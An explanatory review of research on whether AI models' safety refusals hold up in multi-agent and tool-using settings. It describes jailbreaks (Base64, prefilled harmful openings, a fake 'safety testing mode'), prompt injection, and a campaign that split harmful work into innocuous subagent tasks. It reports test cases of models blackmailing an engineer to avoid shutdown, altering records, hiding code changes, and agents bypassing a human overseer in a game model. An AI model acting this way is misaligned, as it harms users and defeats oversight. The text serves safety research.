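# Does safety behavior hold when AI models talk mainly to other models?

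## What safety training covers, and what changes when the other party is a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models to serve as assistants. Part of this work, called safety training, teaches a model to act cautiously and to refuse harmful requests, either in words or by not acting. The training examples come mostly from conversations between one person and one assistant.

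Many models now do much of their work as agents, which means developers have connected them to tools and memory so that they can search files, run code or send mail over many steps. Agents often work with other agents. In these model-to-model exchanges, most of the messages a model reads come from other models, and no person may have looked at any of them. It is hard to test whether models refuse requests and act cautiously as reliably there as they do with a person, because so much else changes at the same time.

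Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy but expected to grow soon, and says exchanges between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those that involve people. In programming, it is already routine for an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, to start subagents, which carry out the tasks and report back. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, works this way, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026). How often agents start subagents depends heavily on the product. On questions about large codebases in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 started at least one subagent in 96 and 99 percent of trials, while two Gemini models with a comparable tool did so in about 1 percent or fewer. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity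 in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where the prompts neither asked for subagents nor ruled them out, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs, GLM-5.3 in 74 and Claude Opus 5 in none. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the running time of agents in the company's research organization at 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor by mid-August 2026, though running time doesn't measure how much the agents read from one another.

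### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts each next piece of text well. At this stage the model will continue almost any text, whether a recipe or a threatening letter, and has no settled habit of refusing.

The developer then collects example dialogues, each pairing a user's request with the reply a good assistant would give, written by a person or another model. The replies decline harmful requests and help with requests that only sound harmful. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to give the example reply to each request. After enough examples, the model is more likely to decline than comply with a new request for malware, even if its wording matches no example.

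Ratings refine the habit. The model produces two replies to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a numerical score r. The standard formula ties scores to choices like this:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two replies have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and a two-point lead for A means an 88 percent chance that the rater prefers A. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to raise the average score of its replies to the training requests, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In a cheaper variant, an AI rater that compares replies against written principles replaces most of the human raters. With either kind of rater, a refusal should score well when the request is harmful and badly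 when it is not.

Raters mostly judge single replies to a user, although developers also train models on longer tasks with tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the model's inputs as conversations in which the model plays only the assistant.

Reinforcement learning improves a model's average reward over the contexts in its training set, where a context is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. It does not directly shape behavior in kinds of context that the set lacks. A distribution shift occurs when the situations a model meets in use differ from those in its training. A shift does not necessarily cause failures, since every new user brings wording that the training set lacked and models mostly handle it. But good behavior in the new situation depends on how well the model generalizes from its training,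 so someone has to check it there.

### One request in five forms

A model cannot observe who it is talking to. It reads a single stream of text, in which labels mark where each message begins and the role of its source. A sample that OpenAI publishes for its open-weight models begins with a system message that gives the model's identity and the date. Next is a developer message, which contains an instruction to always answer in riddles and a list of tools for looking up the weather. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The sample ends with a label for the assistant, and the model writes the text that follows it.

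Role labels determine whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* names five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text in any message have no authority by default, so a model should treat a command on a web page as information about the page. None of the five roles is specific to another agent. The application assigns the labels, and a model built into an application cannot determine whether it has an end user other than the developer.

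Suppose a programming project needs last week's temporary files deleted. The table gives five forms in which an agent could receive this request. The orchestrator and peer versions imitate the layout in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for a feature that lets one model start and coordinate others. A peer is another agent with no authority over the one that reads the message.

| Form | What the agent reads |
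|---|---|
| User turn | Under the user label: "Please delete last week's temporary files from the build folder." |
| Orchestrator's task | Type: new task. Recipient: /root/cleaner. Sender: /root. Payload: "Delete last week's temporary files from the build folder. Report when done." |
| Peer's message | Type: message. Recipient: /root/cleaner. Sender: /root/tester. Payload: "My tests keep running out of disk space. Could you delete last week's temporary files from the build folder?" |
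| Tool result | Under the tool label, after the agent opened a file of notes: "Line 14. To do: delete last week's temporary files from the build folder." |
| Post on a shared board | Under the tool label, after the agent fetched new posts: "Disk space, post 3 of 9, by agent-17. Someone should delete last week's temporary files from the build folder." |

The task is the same in each case, and so is the damage if the folder holds something valuable, but the reasons to obey differ. A user's request is an instruction, while a line in a file of notes is one only if the user has given the file some authority. The user can do this implicitly. For example, OpenAI expects a coding assistant working on a new feature to follow the guidance in the project's README files, because the user would want that. The post on the board could have been written by anyone with access to it.

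A developer who builds a multi-agent system by hand must decide how to label messages from a peer model. The developer may choose the user label, which OpenAI describes as also a catch-all for data, or the tool label. The same message has a person's authority under the user label and none under the tool label. An agent's response to another model can therefore depend on a labeling choice that no one thought of as a safety decision.

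### Attacks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. It can be a role-play, an argument or a false claim of permission. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model receives a message that it is in a special "safety testing mode" and should ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse.

Prompt injection is text in a message or document that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. In another of the company's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarizing it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The assistant should write the email and ask the user about the odd instruction.

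A successful jailbreak gets a model to do something it should do for nobody, or almost nobody, while an injection may get it to do something ordinary for a party with no right to ask. Among agents, the two often overlap. A peer's message that persuades an agent to write malware is a jailbreak, one that makes it drop the user's task and mail out a file is an injection, and a single message could do both.

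The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did the harmful thing. With agents, a low rate can mean that the model refused or that it tried and failed, for example because it could not find the mail it was asked to leak.

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score of zero for harmful compliance, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, a model violates OpenAI's rules if it flatly refuses to tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to watch for. In a team of agents, the equivalent would be a subagent that refuses to delete temporary files because the request came from another model.

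### Four changes under one name

Conversations with other models can differ from the chats used in safety training in at least four ways: a new sender, a new format, the influence of a group, and a long history with no person in it.

A sender is whoever or whatever a message appears to come from, whether a user, a peer, an orchestrator or a document. The model reading the message sees only a name and a label, and cannot check who actually sent it. Anthropic notes that agents have had limited exposure to senders who try to exploit them, because in most applications the agents' sole objective is to fulfill a user's request. A researcher can test the effect of the sender alone by changing only the name or label above a request.

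The format changes when a model acts instead of replying. In a chat, the model outputs text, which has no effect until a person does something with it. An agent may instead output a tool call, which is a message addressed to a program. The application runs the program and appends the result to the stream, and the model continues from there until it ends its turn. During that loop, the agent can delete a file before anyone has read its output. OpenAI asks for extra care at such points because some of these effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. The format can change without a second model being involved. When a single agent works for a single user, the request still comes from a person, so comparing the same request in a chat with and without tools isolates the effect of the format.

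Group influence requires several agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. This definition covers very different degrees of contact. Anthropic finds that agents already work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request going in and a clear result coming out. They have trouble when the others are more like long-lived peers, with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Some systems have no orchestrator, only a shared store that every agent reads and writes. Anthropic warns that agents in these systems can keep responding to each other's findings without the work ever converging. Several peers can also repeat a false claim until it looks like common knowledge, or split a task so finely that no single agent sees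 what it adds up to. A clean test of group influence holds the request and the kind of sender fixed and varies how many peers have already complied.

History is the least visible of the four. In an ordinary chat, a person responds after every reply and can object, but agents can run for hours without that. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest users inside the company, at the 99th percentile, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day across parallel agents, far more than anyone could read in that time.

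When such a history grows longer than the model can take in, software has to shorten it. OpenAI's multi-agent feature does this automatically and separately for each agent, so the user's original words may remain only in condensed form. A subagent may never have received them, because the agent that starts it decides how much of its own context to pass on. Anthropic observes that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through an orchestrator. A limit that the user stated only once, at the start, could be lost this way. Researchers could also test the effect of a longer history by sending the same request from the same sender after ten messages and after a thousand, with everything else fixed.

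Studies often change several of these things at once. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request from a user in a chat 95 times out of 100, but only 60 times out of 100 when the request arrives as a task in a team of ten agents with tools and a day of shared history. A company about to deploy such a team would want to know about the drop, but the drop does not show that the model complies more readily with other models than with people, because the tools or the long history alone might have caused it. Testing every combination of the four changes takes 16 conditions, each with enough attempts to give a stable rate, which becomes expensive when a single attempt lasts a day. The four changes also can't be fully separated, because a group of agents always brings new senders with it. The best a researcher can do is script the peers, varying how many there are and how much they agree while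 keeping the wording of each message the same.

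## Arguments that caution should carry over, and that it should decay

Whether a model stays cautious among other models depends partly on what its safety training taught it. If it learned to refuse certain user messages in a chat, the refusals could weaken when the same request arrives as a task from an orchestrator. If it learned to avoid harm in general, the sender should matter much less. Most of the theory comes from work on single models, but some concerns groups, which can do harm even if each member is as cautious as it would be alone.

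### Abilities that reach further than safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early argument for decay, called mismatched generalization. The text a model first learns to predict is far more varied than its safety examples, so the model gains abilities that those examples don't cover. When a prompt relies on one of these abilities, the model can follow the instruction but has never learned to refuse it in that form, so it complies.

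Their clearest example was Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. Claude v1.3 refused to say what tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign, but answered when asked the same question in Base64. It had probably learned the encoding from web text, while its safety training probably contained no encoded requests. Wei and colleagues also described competing objectives, in which a prompt pits helpfulness against safety, for example by requiring a cheerful opening that makes a refusal unlikely. Attacks based on the two ideas worked on all 32 harmful prompts in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests.

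Those models are old now, but researchers still use the argument. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it by combining attack techniques that a model resists one at a time. Messages between agents could expose the same kind of gap, since models read task payloads and forum threads fluently but have seen few of them in safety training. The gap should be much narrower than with Base64, though, because a peer usually writes a harmful request in plain English.

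Anthropic has found one such gap in its own training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the environments used to train Claude 4 for harmlessness were chats without tool calls. This had been enough when people used models mainly in chats. In fictional tests with tools, however, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether other parts of training had rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the gap was largely responsible. This finding supports mismatched generalization when the format is new. The tests did not compare messages from people with messages from models, so they are not evidence about whether the same happens when the sender is new.

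### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A second argument for decay is that safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training at each token of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

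If the opening of a reply shapes what follows, changing it should change the rest. On 330 harmful instructions, a Llama-2-7B model without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot," the rate fell to 2.1 percent. When they instead supplied the opening of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the supplied text got longer.

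Ordinary training easily produces this pattern. People who write example replies rarely start a harmful answer and then stop to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal, which made several attacks less effective.

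*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains the same pattern mathematically. Once a refusal has begun, even an untrained model can predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. If the model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions, which determines how far training moves them, is less than C√(2ε) for some constant C, a bound that approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Real models only approximate this, since many different wordings can continue a refusal. Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful, even when the refusal up to that point was long. Making refusals deeper is therefore not enough if a model tends to continue whatever is already under way.

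Shallow safety could matter for agents because a tool call may begin with a function name, which leaves no natural place for "I cannot," and because a shared history may contain half-finished harmful work. But Qi and colleagues placed the harmful opening in the model's own reply, whereas a peer's work appears in the model's input. Each new turn also gives the model another chance to refuse. So shallow safety is a better reason to expect failures partway through a reply than to expect models to trust other models more than people.

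Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open-weight reasoning models and found little sign that reasoning before answering corrects a bad start. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether it would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. The signal that predicts refusal became strong only near the end of the prompt, before any visible reasoning, so a label or phrase that changes how a model reads a request might have a lasting effect. *First Token Matters* (2026) also finds that refusal collapses at the start of reasoning, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow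 safety as normal in current models.

However, a model that has stopped refusing may still detect harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a reply, the label that normally opens an assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that label distinguished harmful from harmless content, and did so more clearly the later the label was inserted. The same label opens every new turn an agent takes, which is some reason to expect agents' caution to last through a long exchange.

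### Cautious agents in an unsafe group

A group can also be unsafe without any change in its members. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), argues that safety is often non-compositional, meaning that a group may lack a safety property that all of its members have. One of Anderson's examples is a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the work into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents, so a subagent could be as cautious as ever and still help.

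Giving one agent all the pieces doesn't fully solve this. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models refuse a harmful aim they must piece together from fragments. After extra safety training with either of two methods, a small reasoning model refused every harmful request it could find stated outright, but it remained less reliable when it had to combine fragments. Over-refusal also rose from 1.6 percent to 41.2 percent with one method and 36.4 percent with the other.

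*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical result about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The paper begins with one agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth an unknown amount u, and switching off is worth zero. If asked, the person approves with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means the person makes more mistakes. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative. If its belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this holds exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). So the agent waits when it is unsure enough about the action's value and trusts the person's judgment enough.

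Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. Each agent is corrigible on its own, since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1 first.

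| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, which gives it 0.10 instead of 0.03. Agent 1 still prefers to launch, because waiting would lower its payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. Both launching is therefore the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices where neither agent gains by switching alone. Each agent bypasses the manager because the manager might run only the other campaign.

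The value of 0.48 is close to the limit for a single agent, but the failure does not require a value that close. Applying the formula from Agrawal and colleagues to this example shows that both agents launching is still an equilibrium if the expected values are 0.35 and −0.35. They also prove that individually corrigible agents are corrigible as a group when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values.

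The model has one human overseer and two agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and have fixed beliefs. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two national cyber-defense systems that are in equilibrium if both wait or if both act, so the outcome depends on what each system expects of the other. Language models may not calculate payoffs in this way. Still, the theorem shows that testing each agent alone is not enough to infer that the group will accept correction.

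### Must a closed society of models lose its safety?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of models cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

They represent human standards as an ideal probability distribution π* over all possible outputs. Nearly all of its probability, at least 1 − ε, falls on a set S of safe outputs. If P_t is the distribution from which the society draws its training text in round t, its distance from the ideal is the KL divergence:

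D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / P_t(z)]

The sum runs over every output z. The divergence grows when the society gives little probability to outputs that people would want. In each round the agents generate N samples, possibly filter them by their own criteria, and then adjust their parameters to make those samples as likely as possible. Isolation means that, given the society's current state Θ_t, its next state does not depend on π*:

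P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, π*) = P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t)

The argument then depends on rare outputs. If a kind of safe output has a probability of 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 samples will miss it about 37 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither a set of outputs A nor anything close to it appears in the samples, the probability of A tends to shrink, an assumption they call locality of maintenance. The expected new probability of A is then at most (1 − η)P_t(A) + r_N, where P_t(A) is the current probability, η lies between 0 and 1, and r_N is a remainder.

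Their theorem applies to a stage at which π* gives some set of safe outputs a probability of at least δ, but the society gives that set and its neighbors a probability of at most c/N. The samples will often miss these outputs, so their probability tends to fall. The divergence then grows in one of two ways. In unsafe leakage, probability moves to outputs outside the safe set S. In safe-mode collapse, it stays inside S but concentrates on fewer outputs.

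In safe-mode collapse, divergence can grow without leading to harmful behavior. A society that answered every message with the same polite sentence would be far from π* and might never produce anything dangerous. Wang and colleagues describe something similar on Moltbook, where an agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly praising its "insightful architecture," a poor reply that gave no help with an overthrow.

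Wang and colleagues also show that information about π* in the society's state cannot increase under isolation, though it can stay the same. An isolated society whose parameters never change loses nothing, and one that keeps a copy of its original model could return to it without new human input. Wang and colleagues suggest such resets as a remedy. The loss comes from repeated retraining on incomplete samples, and their corollary is only that isolated societies "typically" degrade, which is weaker than the impossibility they announce.

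Few systems in use meet these conditions. Teams of coding agents, for example, start from a person's task and run programs whose output they did not write. Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook as closed, although people set up its agents and wrote or prompted some of the posts. Reading a post also changes a model's context without retraining it, and the theorem does not cover behavior that changes only because the context has grown. The theorem is more relevant to a developer that repeatedly trains models on the models' own conversations with no outside check.

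Wang and colleagues also tested agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In one version, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents talked and stored summaries in memory. After each of 20 rounds, they attacked the agents with adversarial text attached to 50 harmful requests and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. With reinforcement learning, harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With memory, resistance to the attacks declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

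Both versions got worse, but the agents were already giving quite harmful answers under attack at the start. Neither version used the form of retraining in the theorem, and the researchers describe no comparison group that received outside feedback. Further training can weaken refusals even without a society of agents, and Qi and colleagues cite earlier findings that training a model on harmless data can do this. Showing that isolation caused the decline would require giving similar agents the same amount of training with human feedback and finding that they kept their caution.

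### Why caution might carry over

Before safety training, a model learns to represent many kinds of characters so that it can predict stories, speeches and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, an example of the Assistant refusing to write malware for a user is also evidence about its character. A character that dislikes causing harm should refuse another model too, so caution should carry over as long as the model continues to play that character.

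Some of the best evidence that training works this way comes from experiments, reviewed by Marks and colleagues, in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people. This broad effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because following such a request does not suggest malice. Anthropic has also compared how three models represent different characters internally, and found that the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains what models do.

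Good behavior can spread in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct in the tests with tools to about 1 percent, as did training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling those tests. The advice contained no tool calls, and the user rather than the model faced the dilemma. The researchers had earlier trained on examples that only showed the model behaving well in similar scenarios, and misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the reasons for the behavior worked much better.

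In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from teaching models the reasons for their rules before training them on ordinary chats. In tests where an agent could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced, the average rate of misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent for one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent for another. Chat training alone left the rates far higher. Ordinary chats can therefore be enough to produce caution in a new setting, but whether they are depends on how the model has learned to interpret them.

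The character may also be easier to lose than this suggests. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Agents in a team often have names such as "tester" or "cleaner," which might have a similar effect. Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but in newer tests that simulated deployments, it found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

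### Observations that would separate the arguments

Researchers could give a model the same requests from a person and from another model, and compare how often it refuses each sender. Similar refusal rates across many kinds of requests would favor the view that the model has a general character. If it refused the other model less often, that would favor mismatched generalization, provided that both senders had the same authority. Researchers could then try to close the gap by training the model on the reasons for caution, using only chats with people. If that worked as well as training on messages from other models, it would restore much of the support for the argument from character.

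Failures of composition, in which tasks that seem acceptable separately add up to a harmful plan, need a different test because every agent may behave as it would alone. Researchers could replay each agent's task separately, then show one agent the whole plan. If it accepted each task but refused the plan, the problem would be how the group divided information. Researchers could also check whether retraining had made a long-running group less cautious by restarting its agents with empty histories. If their caution returned, something in the old context would have caused the loss, because restarting does not undo changes to a model's parameters.

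## Refusing in words and refusing in action

Models refuse less reliably once they have tools, even when a person sends the request, so some failures blamed on talking to other models may come from tool use instead. In tests with *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several tool calls, leading models complied with many of the tasks even without a jailbreak. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12 percent of the time in chat and 74 percent of the time when it controlled a web browser.

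### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law for *Behavior Beyond Text*. Half were harmful, made up of 384 requests in three versions each. The first version was an ordinary chat message. The second came with tools, such as ones for making wire transfers or changing a student's grade. The third kept the tools and added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected health data. The rules wrongly flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs with tools.

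The main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led the same model to make an unsafe call once it had tools. Because the measure includes only refused requests, a model can't get a high score just by refusing little in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
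| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Pressure had little effect compared with the size of the existing gap. Command R's low score is less reassuring than it looks because the model rarely used tools. It called a tool for 11 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of harmless ones, and every call for a harmful request was unsafe. Adding explicit safety rules to the system prompt reduced the gap from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

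The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the other versions asked for specific ones, so Gupta and colleagues could not attribute the whole gap to tool access rather than to wording. They also recorded the tool calls without running them and tested only open-weight models.

In a related failure, more capable models sometimes make a forbidden tool call but refuse in their final reply. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found 219 runs with this failure even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79 percent of the runs where it refused in words, compared with 7 percent for Claude.

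Since the final reply came after the tool results, some of these models may have decided to refuse only after seeing the data, but this cannot explain every case. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a page for a harmful purpose. In 33.6 percent of the cases where a model called the tool, it wrote a refusal in the same turn, before it had seen the page.

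A model can also give harmful answers without calling the tool, so counting only tool calls can make it look safer than it is. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 percent of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often answered the others from memory, and 67.2 percent of all its responses were harmful.

### Which part of the format matters

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on requests from *AgentHarm*, moving from chat to tool use in steps. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 percent of the harmful requests in ordinary chat. It refused 96 percent when a system prompt described it as an autonomous assistant with tools but there were no actual tools. Refusals fell to 55 percent when it could see the tools but was told to answer in prose, and to 10 percent when the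 prompt told it to carry out the request with the tools.

All eight models refused less by the last step, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Just making the tools visible produced 23 to 62 percent of the drop, depending on the model. An AI judge scored the chat replies while a program checked for tool calls, but this difference in scoring is unlikely to account for drops this large.

A model may also refuse in chat for reasons unrelated to caution. Without a payment tool, for example, it may decline to move money because it can't. If researchers count that as a safety refusal, adding the tool will seem to make the model less cautious, even though it only made the model able to act. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore did not count replies that cited only missing tools or access. These made up at most 5.2 percent of replies to harmful requests in ordinary chat, too few to explain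 the gap. In one of their examples, Gemma-4-31B noted that it had no tool for amplifying a false story about a company, then wrote the story anyway. The two Llama models are harder to interpret, since 65 and 71 percent of their replies were refusals that gave no reason.

The drop also appeared in a set of 250 scenarios where a user asked the model to send someone else's private information to a person who should not have it. The system prompt forbade this in both formats. Seven of the eight models refused clearly less often with tools, and the change for the eighth, gpt-oss-20b, was small enough to be due to chance.

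### The refusal direction

To find out why refusals fail to carry over, researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They take the activations at the last token before the reply and average them over many harmful requests, then do the same for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is the refusal direction:

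r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The refusal score of a new request is the projection of its activations h onto this direction, s = h · r. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request then scores 6.4 and the average harmless one 1.4. A new request with activations (3, 3) scores 4.2, slightly closer to the harmful average. Real models have thousands of numbers per layer, but the calculation is the same.

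The name can mislead because the direction comes from harmful and harmless requests, not from refusals and answers. To test whether it also causes refusals, Gupta and colleagues added it to the activations for harmless chat requests. Qwen then refused 33 percent of them and Llama 24 percent, but Mistral and Gemma refused almost none. In those two models, the direction may track harm but have little effect on what the model does.

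Giving the models tools lowered the average refusal score for harmful requests in four of the five models, with no clear change in Llama. The score also helped predict which requests would lead to unsafe calls. When a request that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that did not, the first had the lower score 76 to 86 percent of the time.

The lower score does not appear to be the whole cause of the missing refusals, because restoring it did not bring them all back. For each request with tools, Gupta and colleagues reset the score to its value in the matching chat prompt and left the rest of the activations unchanged. This reversed 13 percent of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20 percent in Mistral, 24 percent in Qwen and 34 percent in Command R. In Gemma it reversed 90 percent, but Gemma had made unsafe calls on only 13 percent of the prompts. In every model, most reversals happened because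 the model made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe.

This may have done so little for several reasons. The researchers changed one number at one layer, but refusal may depend on other directions, layers or positions in the text. In Llama, tools had barely lowered the score, so there was little to restore. The direction recomputed from prompts with tools also differed greatly from the chat direction in Llama and Command R, which suggests that the chat direction misses much of what matters when those models have tools. The score also seems to affect whether a model acts at all more than how safely it acts. Raising it far enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama also removed 87 to 90 percent of their harmless ones.

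### Weaker signal or higher threshold

A tool specification gives the model a tool's name, purpose and required inputs. Developers usually write it as a schema, a layout of nested, labeled fields. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tool Specifications Matter* that this layout causes much of the problem.

Researchers computed a refusal direction from chats, then added the parts of an agent's context one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, a harmful request scored higher on this direction than a harmless one 93 percent of the time in chat. Adding an agent's role description left this unchanged, instructions for using tools reduced it to 89 percent, and the tools' specifications reduced it to 74 percent. Harmless filler text of about the same length left it at 92 percent, so length did not cause the drop.

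The researchers tested the layout and the meaning separately. When they rewrote the specifications as plain text with the same information, the figure recovered to 89 percent. When they kept the schema but replaced its words with nonsense, it reached only 78 percent. Two other small models gave similar results. Pan and colleagues suggest that during training, models mostly see schemas when they are supposed to act, so the layout may prompt action.

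They used this to build a safeguard in which the model first reads the plain-text specifications and judges whether the request is safe, and only then can act with the original ones. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful *AgentHarm* requests rose from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. The same check with schemas reached 45.0 percent, so the extra check and the change of layout both helped. However, GPT-5.4-mini refused more harmful requests when it judged them with schemas (66.4 percent) than with plain text (57.4 percent), although it handled more requests correctly overall with plain text.

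Rodríguez and colleagues give less weight to the explanation that the harm signal is weaker when models have tools. In the models they tested, a harm direction computed from chats still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well when the model had tools. They then compared refusals at equal harm scores. In chat, models refused even requests with low scores, but with tools they mostly refused only above a much higher threshold. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates in the two formats differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

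These accounts are compatible, since a signal can weaken and remain readable while the threshold for refusing also rises. They differ on whether tools act specifically against refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pan and colleagues found that schemas moved harmful requests away from refusal at every layer. Rodríguez and colleagues found that switching from chat to tools moved activations about as far along the harm direction as along random ones. However, they changed the whole prompt, while Pan and colleagues changed only the layout of the specifications. On either account, an agent's refusals should weaken whether the request comes from a user or a peer, because the specifications are in its context in both cases.

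### Limits outside the model

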